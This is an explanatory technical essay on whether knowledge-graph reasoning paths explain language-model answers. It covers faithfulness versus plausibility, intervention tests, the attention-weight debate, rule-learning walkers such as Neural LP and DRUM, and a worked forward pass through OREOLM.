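# Do knowledge-graph reasoning paths make language-model answers more interpretable?

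## What a graph path is and what it would mean for it to explain an answer

Knowledge-graph question answering means answering an ordinary-language question from a knowledge graph, a store of facts in which labelled relations join entities such as people, cities and currencies. Large open graphs include Wikidata, DBpedia and Freebase. *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts Freebase at around 88 million entities and 126 million facts. Researchers have recently connected such graphs to language models, which are neural networks that learn to continue text. These models can answer questions, but their fluent answers sometimes contain invented facts. A combined system can print its answer together with the path through the graph from the question to that answer. Its builders often present the path as the reason for the answer, and call the system interpretable because of it.

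Whether they are right depends on what we expect a reason to do. A path can consist entirely of real facts and still fail to justify the answer, or it can justify the answer without having helped produce it.

### Triples, hops and paths

A knowledge graph is made up of triples, each consisting of a first entity, a relation and a second entity, as in (Paris, capital of, France). *Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Lan, He and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, calls a question simple if a single triple answers it. "What currency is used by the country whose capital is Paris?" is not simple. The question doesn't name France, and the graph may have no triple linking Paris to the euro. A system has to find Paris in the graph, follow "capital of" to France, and then follow "currency" to the euro. Each step is called a hop, so this is a two-hop question, and France, the unnamed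 entity in the middle, is its bridge entity.

Luo and colleagues give the formal version. The graph is a set of triples $(e, r, e')$, where $e$ and $e'$ are entities and $r$ is a relation. A relation path is a sequence of relations $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_l$ with the entities left out; for the Paris question it is "capital of", then "currency". Fill in the entities and the result is a reasoning path:

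$$\text{Paris} \xrightarrow{\text{capital of}} \text{France} \xrightarrow{\text{currency}} \text{euro}$$

The same relation path leads from Tokyo to the yen. It can also branch if a graph keeps past currencies without their dates. The second hop from France then reaches both the franc and the euro, and something other than the path has to choose between them. Hop counts also depend on how the graph stores facts. Freebase uses an artificial node to connect the parts of a three-part statement, such as a marriage together with its year, so a step that a person would count as one hop can take two in the data.

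Lan and colleagues point out that the usual training data sets contain only questions and answers, without the correct paths marked. So a system that reaches the euro by a nonsensical path earns the same credit in training as one that reaches it through France.

### How the model can answer without the graph

A language model can answer the Paris question without a graph. Its training text repeatedly states that Paris is the capital of France and that France uses the euro, and training adjusts the model's weights so that it can complete either statement (this is its parametric knowledge). It may then chain the two facts internally. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, answers a question of the same shape, the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found an internal step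 that represents Texas on the way to "Austin". *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) had reported that in older models, an indirect mention of the bridge entity raised the model's internal recall of it in about 70% of cases. The model may not need to chain the facts at all, since "Paris" and "euro" appear together in so much text that a direct association between the two words would be enough. So when a coupled system prints "euro" next to Paris → France → euro, the answer and the path look the same whether the model used the graph or ignored it.

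The model's weights are a poorer source for less familiar facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o, after extra training on invented facts, failed to combine two of them without written steps, though they could succeed when one of the two facts was real. A question about Paris is therefore a very poor demonstration of a graph-based system, much worse than a question about people and places that nobody has written about.

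### Four claims that a path can carry

The easiest claim to check is that a path is traceable, meaning that every step is a fact in the graph, because anyone with access to the graph can look up the triples. But a traceable path can lead to a correct answer without giving a reason for it. For example, a graph might contain the facts that Paris is twinned with Rome, Rome is in Italy, and Italy uses the euro. These facts form a path from Paris to the euro, which is the correct currency, but the currency of a twin city's country has no bearing on what France uses.

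The Rome path lacks support, which requires that the facts on a path, taken together, be enough to single out the answer. A chain of facts can have support without being traceable. Suppose a model writes that Paris is the capital of France and that France uses the euro, but the graph lacks the triple for France's currency, since all large graphs have gaps. The chain is true and sufficient to single out the answer, but one of its steps is not in the graph.

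A path can also fail to support its answer in ways that are easy to miss. An example that Luo and colleagues use to explain their method answers the question "Who is the child of Alice" with a path on which Alice is married to Bob and Bob is the father of Charlie. Bob may have had Charlie with somebody else, so a reader who accepts this path has added a premise that the two triples do not contain. Their other example looks for Justin Bieber's brother by going from him to a parent and then to that parent's son, which also leads back to Bieber himself.

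A rationale (the reason the system offers, here the path) is faithful if it reflects what the answer depended on, whether or not it supports that answer. The path through France is traceable and supports the answer "euro", but it is not faithful if the model would have answered "euro" without the graph. Suppose instead that a system goes through Rome, so that editing Italy's currency changes its answer about France. If that system prints the Rome path, it gives a faithful account of bad reasoning, which is more useful to an engineer looking for the fault than the unfaithful path through France.

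A path is useful to a reader if it helps them do something, such as accept a right answer or catch a wrong one. A traveller can check both facts on the France path in a minute and be right to rely on the euro, even if the model never used the graph. A faithful path, one that matches the system's computation exactly, can still be useless to most readers if it is written in Freebase's own notation, where the television producer Jeff Probst is "m.02pbp9" and Shelley Wright, whom he married, is "m.0j6d0bg".

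These claims are hard to keep apart because the literature uses the word "faithful" for several of them. *Reasoning on Graphs*, which has the word in its subtitle, applies it to relation paths that exist in the graph and connect the entity in the question to the answer. This is traceability, which is useful because language models make up intermediate facts, but a system can be fully traceable even if its answers come from the model's weights.

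### Faithfulness and plausibility

The distinction between faithfulness and persuasiveness owes much to an opinion piece, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. In it, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An interpretation can have either without the other. Their clearest example is a model with a second component, trained on human-written explanations, that explains predictions after the fact. Its explanations will sound right, but nothing ties them to how the first component reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most that a judge given a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation will mistake that explanation for the model's actual reasons.

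Graph paths are particularly prone to this problem because each link is a true statement about the world, so readers who verify the links may feel that they have also verified the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users perform better with explanations does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with the highlights, even though the highlights would reflect nothing about how the system works. Similarly, if a system's paths happened to be tidy for right answers and rambling for wrong ones, the paths would help readers whether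 or not the answers depended on them.

They also argue that claims of interpretability by design need the same testing as explanations added afterwards. This applies to systems that walk through a graph as part of their architecture, such as OREOLM, in which a language model steers the walk. The fact that the walk is a component of the system does not establish that it explains the answer.

More recently, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, also define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the process behind the prediction. They distinguish this from faithfulness to the input, meaning that the output agrees with the material the user supplied. If a model receives the France path in its prompt and answers "euro", its answer agrees with the input, but the model might have given the same answer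 without the path.

### Why an intervention is better evidence than an example

Papers in this area commonly show a few questions with their paths and let the reader see how sensible the paths are. Compare two hypotheses about such an example: the model used the path ($U$), or it answered from its weights and the path merely accompanied the answer ($W$). For a well-known fact, a correct answer beside a sensible path is about equally likely either way:

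$$\frac{P(\text{answer matches path} \mid U)}{P(\text{answer matches path} \mid W)} \approx 1$$

Evidence that is equally likely under both hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of one and gives no reason to favor either, even after a thousand such examples. An intervention, a deliberate change to the graph or the path, distinguishes between them. Suppose we replace the triple (France, currency, euro) with (France, currency, yen) and ask again. The answer should change to "yen" if it comes from the graph and stay "euro" if it comes from the weights.

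This kind of test predates graph-based systems. Jacovi and Goldberg describe erasure, in which the experimenter removes the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and expects the prediction to change, or removes the unimportant parts and expects it to stay the same. Two measures generalise this idea. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's output changes when the important parts are removed, and sufficiency is how closely those parts alone reproduce it. For a graph, the experimenter deletes the path and keeps everything else, then keeps only the path. Swapping a fact is usually more informative than deleting it, because a deletion can change the answer just by making the input look odd, whereas a switch to "yen" that was predicted in advance is unlikely to happen by accident. As a control, the experimenter should also edit a triple off the path, such as the capital of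 Peru, which should leave the answer unchanged.

Experiments inside the network follow the same reasoning. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on invented entities and relations. They located the point where the network represents the bridge entity and replaced that representation with one of the same entity taken from a different fact. As training went on, the network's final answer was more and more often still correct after the replacement. To rule out the possibility that the network wasn't using that point at all, they also put random noise there, and performance dropped. The experiment is also relevant to paths because the network could hold both facts of a two-hop question and still fail to combine them. It failed consistently when the second fact had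 appeared in training only on its own and never as the second hop of a question.

Interventions are hard to interpret when the answer does not change. Suppose someone deletes the euro triple and the model still answers "euro". The model may never have used the graph, or it may have used the graph and relied on its weights only once the triple was gone. Wang and colleagues report a version of this objection to tests that edit a model's written reasoning. Removing a step from the text leaves the knowledge in the parameters, so the model may rebuild what is missing. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the path was not necessary, but not that it played no part. A contradictory edit reduces this ambiguity but does not remove it, since a model might take in the yen triple and override it. Invented entities reduce it further, because the weights contain no facts about them.

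The results will also rarely be a plain yes or no. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic can find a counterexample to almost any explanation method, and they would rather know how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs. A path system could easily be faithful on questions about obscure villages but not on questions about Paris. The GRACE test applies this kind of intervention systematically by building five altered versions of a question's graph while keeping the question fixed.

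### The dispute over attention weights

Several systems derive their paths from attention weights, the numbers that set how much each part of the input contributes to a network's next computation. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether such weights explain anything. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, and found that attention agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance (average rank correlations with gradient-based scores ran from 0.08 to 0.47). They could also rearrange the weights drastically without changing the prediction. In one negative film review, the emphasis moved from "waste" to "was" and the score stayed at 0.01. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that this test was unfair because it altered the weights by hand, one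 text at a time, and separated them from the network that had computed them. They instead trained complete rival networks, which matched the original predictions with different attention, though the differences were less extreme than in Jain and Wallace's rearrangements. When a simpler classifier of film reviews used the rivals' weights as a guide, it scored 0.700, against 0.905 with the ordinary weights. On two news data sets, attention spread evenly over all words did about as well as learned attention, which makes those sets useless for deciding the question. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can offer a plausible explanation, but that their own results give reason for caution to anyone who wants the single faithful one.

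It is uncertain how much of this carries over to question answering. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports trying to train the same kind of rival for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method did not produce different attention on those tasks. This fits Wiegreffe and Pinter's earlier point that yes-or-no classification reduces a long text to one number, so many weightings can yield the same result. Fewer weightings can yield the same answer when a system must choose one entity among thousands. Still, failing to find a rival explanation is a weak reason to trust the existing one. If a system puts most of its attention on the edge from France to the euro, we can test whether the answer depends on that edge by changing it and asking the question again.

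## Walkers that use only the graph, and whether their learned rules explain them

An intervention is easiest to interpret when a system can get its answer from only one place, which is nearly true of some question-answering systems that predate today's language models. These walkers start at the entity in the question and follow the graph's relations, using weights learned from example answers. The weights determine which relations to follow for each kind of question, but contain no facts about Paris or the euro. If we delete France's currency triple, the walker can no longer reach the euro through France. Paths have about as good a chance of explaining answers here as in any system, but the rules that researchers extract from these walkers account for only a small share of their predictions.

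### A hop as a multiplication

Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017), in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*, introduced an early walker of this kind, called Neural LP. They represent each relation $r$ as a square matrix $M_r$ with a row and a column for every entity. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is 1 if the relation leads from entity $j$ to entity $i$, and 0 otherwise. The walker's position is a list $p$ with one score per entity. At the start, the entity in the question has a score of 1 and everything else has 0. In its simplest form, a hop multiplies this list by a weighted mixture of the relation matrices:

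$$p_{t+1} = \sum_r w_{t,r}\, M_r\, p_t$$

Suppose training has given the first hop a weight of 0.9 on "capital of" and 0.1 on "twinned with", and the second hop 0.8 on "currency" and 0.2 on "located in". Starting from Paris, the first hop gives France 0.9 and Rome 0.1. The second hop gives the euro 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, Europe 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and Italy 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The remaining 0.08 disappears because Rome has no currency triple. The walker answers "euro", and multiplying the weights shows that the path through France produced the euro's entire score.

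The hop is soft because it follows every relation at once, to different degrees. This makes the walker trainable by gradient descent. The calculation uses only multiplication and addition, so we can work out how each weight affects the right answer's score. For example, raising the weight on "capital of" by 0.01 raises the euro's score by 0.008. Training repeats such small adjustments over many questions, and nobody has to mark the correct path.

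An entity's score is a weighted count of the paths that reach it, although descriptions of these systems often loosely call it a probability. If the graph also lists the franc as a currency of France, the hop gives each currency 0.72 instead of splitting it between them. If two paths lead to the same entity, their scores add up.

In Neural LP, a small recurrent network sets the weights for each query. A second set of weights lets each hop start from the result of any earlier one, so a rule can use fewer hops than the maximum. Yang and colleagues extract readable rules from the trained system by multiplying out the weights, which gives each relation path a confidence. Their top rule for where a person got married goes from the person to their country of nationality, and then to any place in that country. Its confidence is 1.00 only because they divide every confidence by the highest one for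 the same relation. The rule is a sensible hint, but it leaves thousands of candidate places.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the rules carry over to entities absent from training. In this test, on a difficult subset of Freebase, Neural LP ranked the right answer in its top ten 28.0% of the time, against 36.2% in the ordinary test. TransE, which relies on an embedding (a learned list of numbers) for each entity, did so 0.5% of the time. This is good evidence that Neural LP gets its information about particular entities from the graph. The system also answered 94.6% of questions about films correctly, but most of the rules it learned for that task used a single relation, so the result is weak evidence about multi-hop reasoning.

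### Taking one edge at a time

Other walkers follow a single edge at each hop. Xiong, Hoang and Wang's *DeepPath* (2017) and Das and colleagues' MINERVA, from *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer* (2018), use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The choice between edges is discrete, so gradients can't pass through it, and the walker has to learn from complete attempts.

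The resulting path records the moves the walker actually made, which a soft walker cannot offer, but it doesn't show why the walker chose those edges. *DRUM* (Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues, 2019), which introduces a soft walker, does not count MINERVA as fully interpretable because it relies on embeddings, which people cannot read as rules. MINERVA's accuracy was competitive with DRUM's. Its mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the rank of the correct answer, was 0.82 on medical concepts and 0.72 on kinship, against 0.81 and 0.61 for DRUM. DRUM led on larger data sets from WordNet (0.49 to 0.45) and Freebase (0.34 to 0.29).

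Rewarding a walker for reaching the right entity also has the same weakness as training on answers alone, because the path through Rome receives the full reward.

### The mixing problem

Soft walkers have a different weakness, which comes from setting the weights for each hop separately. Suppose we want to predict where people live, and two relation paths are useful: "lives in, then located in" and "spouse, then lives in". To use both equally, the walker puts a weight of one half on "lives in" and one half on "spouse" at the first hop, then one half on "located in" and one half on "lives in" at the second. Multiplying out gives four relation paths:

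| Relation path | Weight | Intended |
|---|---|---|
| lives in, then located in | ½ × ½ = ¼ | yes |
| spouse, then lives in | ½ × ½ = ¼ | yes |
| lives in, then lives in | ½ × ½ = ¼ | no |
| spouse, then located in | ½ × ½ = ¼ | no |

The two unintended paths do no harm in a graph where cities have no "lives in" triples and people have no "located in" triples. They cause problems when the relations can follow one another in any order, as family relations often can.

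Suppose Cora's parents are Mia and Paul. Mia has a brother, Tom, and a sister, Sue, who is married to Karl. Two paths lead to Cora's uncles: "parent, then brother" and "aunt, then husband". With all weights at one half, these intended paths give Tom and Karl a quarter each. But "parent, then husband" leads from Mia to Paul, so Cora's father also gets a quarter, as much as her uncle Karl. Tom gets another quarter through "aunt, then brother", for a total of one half.

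No choice of weights avoids this. Let the first intended path have weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ at its two hops, and the second $b_1$ and $b_2$. The unintended paths then have weights $a_1b_2$ and $b_1a_2$, and

$$(a_1a_2)(b_1b_2) = (a_1b_2)(b_1a_2).$$

If both intended paths have a positive weight, so do both unintended ones, and at least one of those weighs no less than the lighter intended path. Sadeghian and colleagues prove a general version for longer rules. For example, learning two three-hop rules that differ at every hop also produces at least two unintended rules, each with a confidence no lower than that of the less confident intended rule. They show that Neural LP has this problem for rules of its maximum length.

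The effect is visible in the rules that Neural LP learned from a data set of family relationships. Its top rule for "son", that the brother of someone's son is also their son, is correct. Its second rule is that someone's brother is their son. Sadeghian and colleagues attribute this error to the relation "brother", which appears in both rules.

DRUM's answer is to run several soft walkers side by side and add their scores:

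$$\sum_{j=1}^{L}\ \prod_{i=1}^{T}\ \sum_{k} a_{j,i,k}\,M_k$$

Here $L$ is the number of walkers, $T$ is the maximum number of hops, and $a_{j,i,k}$ is the weight that walker $j$ puts on relation $k$ at hop $i$. One relation leaves the walker where it is, so rules can be shorter than $T$ hops. With two walkers, the first can put all its weight on "parent, then brother" and the second on "aunt, then husband", so Paul is no longer counted among Cora's uncles. Sadeghian and colleagues prove that $r$ walkers can represent any $r$ rules without adding others. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them. In the experiments, $L$ was three or four, and recurrent networks generated the weights so that what DRUM learned about one relation could help with another.

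The learned rules did improve. Two computer science students, who did not know which system had produced which list, read the rules in order of confidence and marked the first wrong one. For "father" they accepted five DRUM rules before an error, against two for Neural LP. For "sister" they accepted ten against three, and for "uncle" six from each system. Lv and colleagues' benchmark *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?* (2021) similarly scores whether paths are reasonable. Judging rules this way would catch the rule that brothers are sons, but not a sensible rule that has little to do with the system's predictions, because it doesn't check how the system uses its rules.

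### Checking the rules against the predictions

Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, made that check for Neural LP. They treat a fact as predicted when its score exceeds a threshold, and compare the model's predictions with the facts that follow from the extracted rules. The rules are sound if the model predicts everything they derive, and complete if they derive everything the model predicts. Tena Cucala and colleagues call a set of rules faithful if it is both sound and complete on every possible graph. This standard is strict, but it tests only the model's outputs, so a model that meets it may or may not compute them the way the rules suggest.

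Rules are sound if they never derive a fact that the model doesn't predict. This is easy to ensure by keeping only rules whose confidence is above the threshold. Every match of a rule adds to a fact's score, so a single match of such a rule is enough to produce the prediction. If we also keep weaker rules, the set may not be sound.

Completeness is impossible in general, and a few triples are enough to prove it. Suppose a model predicts that one person has heard of another from the relation path "knows, then knows". Each matching path adds 0.5 to the score, and the threshold is 0.75. In the first graph, Ann knows Bob and Bob knows Dan. The one path from Ann to Dan gives a score of 0.5, so the model predicts nothing. In the second graph, Ann also knows Carl, and Carl knows Dan. The two paths give a score of 1.0, so the model predicts that Ann has heard of Dan.

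An ordinary if-then rule cannot reproduce this, because it applies as soon as its conditions match once and cannot require two people in them to be different. If we rename Carl as Bob in the second graph, we get the first graph, and any rule that applied before still applies. But the model predicts nothing in the first graph, so any rules we extract will either miss the prediction in the second graph or make a false one in the first.

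This is a problem for any system that prints one path as its reason. In the second graph, Ann → Bob → Dan is made of real facts and the model did use it. The path passes the comprehensiveness test because deleting it would change the prediction, but it fails the sufficiency test because the model would predict nothing from that path alone. If we add a third acquaintance who knows Dan, the score rises to 1.5, and deleting any one path leaves 1.0, which is still above the threshold. No single path is then sufficient or necessary, although the prediction comes entirely from the graph. Someone who deleted the printed path and saw no change might wrongly conclude that the model had not used that path.

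Counting also mattered a great deal in practice. Tena Cucala and colleagues trained three-hop models on twelve benchmark graphs and extracted as many sound rules as they could. On the graphs based on Freebase and NELL (a collection of facts extracted from web pages), the rules often derived less than 3% of the model's predictions. On the WordNet-based graphs, they typically derived 5% to 30%. The confidence of a three-hop rule is the product of seven weights, each usually below 0.5, and seven factors of 0.5 multiply to about 0.008. Few rules can pass the threshold by themselves, so most predictions depend on several matches adding up.

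DRUM combines several walkers and handles shorter rules differently, so these results do not automatically apply to it. *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) showed that DRUM has the same problem. In the paper's example, a medical model diagnoses Alice with flu only if she has been in contact with at least two flu patients. The natural rule to print would be that contact with a flu patient implies flu, but a doctor who relied on it would expect diagnoses that the model doesn't make. On twelve benchmark graphs, the extracted rules covered less than 7% of DRUM's predictions.

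So DRUM produced rules that people judged to be better, and those rules still left more than nine in ten of its predictions unexplained.

### What exact rules cost

To fix this, Tena Cucala and colleagues propose replacing every sum in Neural LP with a maximum. A fact's score is then the weight of its best path, however many other paths there are. In the example with Ann and Dan, the score is 0.5 in both graphs, and the model predicts nothing in either. With this change, the original method of extracting rules becomes exact, provided it uses the same threshold as the predictions. Performance on the twelve benchmarks and training time were about the same as before. Because the best path is now sufficient for the answer, there is a strong case for using this approach in systems that print one path as the reason for an answer.

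DRUM was harder to repair. Wang and colleagues extended the rule language with conditions that two entities be different, so that rules can express counts. The flu rule then requires contact with two distinct patients, and the full set of such rules reproduces the model exactly. But the number of possible rules grows so fast that extracting them all is rarely practical. A second method extracts only the rules needed to explain every prediction on one graph, and it took less than three minutes on each benchmark. If the graph changes, these rules remain sound but may no longer cover all the predictions.

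They also replaced the sums in DRUM with maximums, and the resulting drop in performance varied widely. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predictions that are correct with the share of correct facts that the model finds. The partly simplified version takes the maximum within each walker but still adds the walkers' results together, while the fully simplified version uses maximums throughout.

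| Benchmark graph | Original DRUM | Partly simplified | Fully simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase, version 1 | 45.9 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| NELL, version 1 | 85.4 | 81.4 | 31.9 |
| WordNet, version 2 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 |
| Family | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

The fully simplified version can no longer combine different kinds of evidence. For example, it cannot express the rule that someone who was born in a country and lives there is a citizen. The collapse on the NELL graph suggests that some tasks need such combinations, and for those tasks a single path is the wrong form of explanation.

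Rules that match a model exactly can also be hard to read. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many of their rules have a large number of conditions. Many of the top rules from the partly simplified version on the family data included conditions that made no practical difference, which they take as a sign of overfitting.

Researchers have since asked the same question about graph neural networks, which pass numerical messages along the edges of a graph. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) gives a negative answer in its title for one common type, and *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025) covers another.

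### Systems whose relations can be read off

Neural LP and DRUM include a procedure for turning weights into rules, but other systems are described as interpretable only because a person can read the relation they predict at each hop.

The network in Zhou, Huang and Zhu's *An Interpretable Reasoning Network for Multi-Relation Question Answering* (2018) starts from a numerical state that represents the entity in the question. For "How old is Obama's daughter?", it predicts the relation "children", adds it to the state, and subtracts it from its representation of the question so that it won't analyse the word "daughter" again. It then predicts "age". After each hop it also picks the entity that best fits the state, which gives the path Barack Obama → Malia Obama → 18. Zhou and colleagues call these predictions traceable, meaning that people can observe them.

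The predicted relations on this path feed into the next state, so changing one can change the answer. Zhou and colleagues present manual changes to intermediate predictions as a benefit of the design. But the network only predicts the intermediate entity from the state and never feeds it back in. If we replaced Malia Obama with somebody else in the printed path, the calculation of the age would be exactly the same.

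The network also answers from its embeddings, without looking up triples. Training fits these embeddings to the graph, so that the state for "Obama" plus "children" lands near Malia. Zhou and colleagues count it as an advantage that the network can still reach Malia if the graph lacks the triple connecting her to her father. That helps with incomplete graphs, but a printed path can then contain a step that isn't in the graph. Deleting a triple after training would also have no effect on the answer, so the simple test that works on Neural LP fails here.

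Their evidence includes state-of-the-art accuracy on two data sets. For one of these, PathQuestion, they generated the questions from two-hop and three-hop paths in Freebase, so every question came with a correct path. The full version of the network trained on those paths as well as on the answers, so its path accuracy measures only how well its paths agree with the data set's.

*Towards Large-Scale Interpretable Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Dialogue Systems* (Tuan, Beygi and colleagues, 2022) presents DiffKG, which returns to walking on the graph itself. A language model (GPT-2 or T5, both small and old by current standards) reads the conversation and predicts the relation weights for all hops in advance. To handle a graph with about 1.2 million triples, DiffKG stores the first entity, relation and second entity of each triple in three sparse tables. For each triple, a hop multiplies the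 first entity's current score by the relation's weight and passes the result to the second entity. DiffKG then rescales the scores, which would otherwise shrink from hop to hop, as in the Paris example, where 0.08 went missing.

Tuan and colleagues describe DiffKG's reasoning paths as fully interpretable because they consist of the predicted relations, but two parts of the system lie outside those paths. The first is an operation that compares entities using embeddings of their text. DiffKG blends this operation with each hop to handle requests such as finding the nearest shopping mall. The relations may show that the system looked up distances, but not why it chose a mall three miles away over one five miles away.

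The second is the final response. DiffKG passes the top-scoring entities and the whole conversation to the language model, which writes the reply. The model's training text is unlikely to contain the distance to a particular petrol station. But in another example conversation, a user asks about a song by Kesha, and the model might well produce "Your Love Is My Drug" from its training, whether or not the walk had found it. OREOLM, whose walk takes account of the text around each entity, also joins a walker to a language model, so its answers could likewise come from the language model rather than the walk.

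Tuan and colleagues also modified triples in the graph and report that DiffKG was robust to the changes. This counts in favour of the paths only if the responses changed to match the edited facts.

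## How OREOLM lets a language model steer a walk through a graph

DiffKG uses its language model before and after the walk, while OREOLM puts the walk in the middle of the language model's computation. The model picks relations, gets a result back from the graph, and uses that result as it continues to process the question. *Empowering Language Models with Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Question Answering* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced this design and presented its paths as rationales for the model's decisions.

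A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which revises a vector (a list of numbers) for every word or part of a word in the text. Hu and colleagues insert extra layers between the existing ones, like the filling in an Oreo, which gives OREOLM its name. Each extra layer makes one hop through a version of Wikidata with about 4.9 million entities, 2,008 relations and 45 million edges. They built OREOLM on two language models: T5, which writes out an answer, and RoBERTa, which fills in blanks.

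### Where the walk starts

At question time, Hu and colleagues first use a separate model, GENRE, to identify the entities the question mentions, and they keep its five best candidates for each mention. The walk for a question about Paris could therefore start partly at Paris, Texas. The starting position for mention $i$ is a distribution $\pi_i^{(0)}$, a row of probabilities with one entry for each entity in the graph.

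OREOLM then adds three special tokens to the text around each mention. An entity marker before the mention helps to train the entity embeddings. The language model uses a relation marker just after the mention to collect information about which relation to follow. A result marker next to the relation marker receives what the walk finds. A question with three mentions gets three sets of markers and three walks.

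### One hop

At hop $t$, the language model has computed a vector for the relation marker of mention $i$. A small neural network and a rescaling step called layer normalisation turn that vector into a query $q_i^{(t)}$. OREOLM also stores a learned vector $k_r$ for each relation $r$. The dot product of the query with $k_r$ gives the relation a score, and the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities:

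$$\gamma_{i,r}^{(t)} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i^{(t)} \cdot k_r\right)}{\sum_{r'} \exp\left(q_i^{(t)} \cdot k_{r'}\right)}$$

Here $\gamma_{i,r}^{(t)}$ is the probability of relation $r$, and the sum in the denominator runs over every relation $r'$ in the graph. A relation that scores 0.85 higher than another is about 2.3 times as probable.

The second step applies these probabilities to the graph. It uses one matrix $A_r$ for each relation $r$, as Neural LP does, but with the starting entities in the rows and the entities they lead to in the columns. OREOLM adds up the matrices, weighting each by its relation's probability, and then divides every row by its total:

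$$\tilde{A}_i^{(t)} = \sum_r w_r\, \gamma_{i,r}^{(t)}\, A_r, \qquad M_i^{(t)} = \left(D_i^{(t)}\right)^{-1} \tilde{A}_i^{(t)}, \qquad \pi_i^{(t)} = \pi_i^{(t-1)} M_i^{(t)}$$

The learned weight $w_r$ represents the importance of relation $r$ and is the same for every question. $D_i^{(t)}$ is a diagonal matrix of the row totals of $\tilde{A}_i^{(t)}$, so multiplying by its inverse divides each row by its total. The resulting matrix $M_i^{(t)}$ contains the probability of moving from each entity to each other entity, and multiplying the old position by it gives the new position $\pi_i^{(t)}$.

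This step works like the earlier walkers' soft hop, except that the language model sets the weights from the whole question and the division prevents any probability from being lost. The mixing problem remains because every entity the walk has reached shares the same relation probabilities.

The third step sends the result back. OREOLM stores an embedding of 128 numbers for every entity, and these embeddings form the rows of a matrix $V$. It averages them, weighted by the current distribution:

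$$v_i^{(t)} = g^{(t)}\left(\pi_i^{(t)} V\right), \qquad \hat{z}_i^{(t)} = \mathrm{LN}\left(z_i^{(t)} + v_i^{(t)}\right)$$

The function $g^{(t)}$ is another small network, which converts the average into a vector of the language model's width. $z_i^{(t)}$ is the result marker's vector before the addition, $\hat{z}_i^{(t)}$ is the same vector after it, and LN is layer normalisation.

Another block of ordinary language-model layers can then pass information from the result marker to any word in the question and to the relation marker, which is how the first hop influences the second. After this block, a second inserted layer repeats the three steps, starting from where the first hop ended.

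### A forward pass by hand

Take the question about the currency of the country whose capital is Paris, and a graph with six entities and five edges. Paris is the capital of France and is twinned with Rome. France has the euro as its currency and is located in Europe. Rome is located in Italy. Suppose that entity linking puts all the starting probability on the right Paris, that every $w_r$ is 1, and that the language model predicts these relation probabilities:

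| Relation | Hop one | Hop two |
|---|---|---|
| capital of | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| twinned with | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| currency | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| located in | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Only two edges leave Paris, one to France with a weight of 0.56 and one to Rome with a weight of 0.24. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.70 for France and 0.30 for Rome. Paris has no outgoing edges for "currency" or "located in", so the division redistributes the 0.20 that the model put on them to the two existing edges.

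At the second hop, the edges from France have weights of 0.48 and 0.32, which become 0.60 for the euro and 0.40 for Europe. Rome has a single edge, to Italy. Its weight is only 0.32, but dividing 0.32 by itself gives 1, so all of Rome's probability moves to Italy. Multiplying along each path gives:

$$\text{Paris} \to \text{France} \to \text{euro}: \quad 0.70 \times 0.60 = 0.42$$

$$\text{Paris} \to \text{Rome} \to \text{Italy}: \quad 0.30 \times 1.00 = 0.30$$

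$$\text{Paris} \to \text{France} \to \text{Europe}: \quad 0.70 \times 0.40 = 0.28$$

If we print only the most probable path as the reason for the answer, we print the right path but leave out the other paths, which hold 58% of the probability.

The language model receives neither a path nor a list of entities. To see what it does receive, give each entity an embedding of two numbers instead of 128:

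| Entity | Probability | Embedding | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| euro | 0.42 | (5, 0) | (2.1, 0.0) |
| Italy | 0.30 | (1, 2) | (0.3, 0.6) |
| Europe | 0.28 | (0, 5) | (0.0, 1.4) |
| Total | 1.00 | | (2.4, 2.0) |

The vector (2.4, 2.0) goes through the network $g$ and into the result marker. Here it is closer to Italy's embedding than to the euro's, even though the euro has the highest probability. Using two dimensions exaggerates the problem, since 128 dimensions leave much more room to keep entities apart. But averaging still loses information, because any subgraph with 130 or more entities has different distributions over them with exactly the same average.

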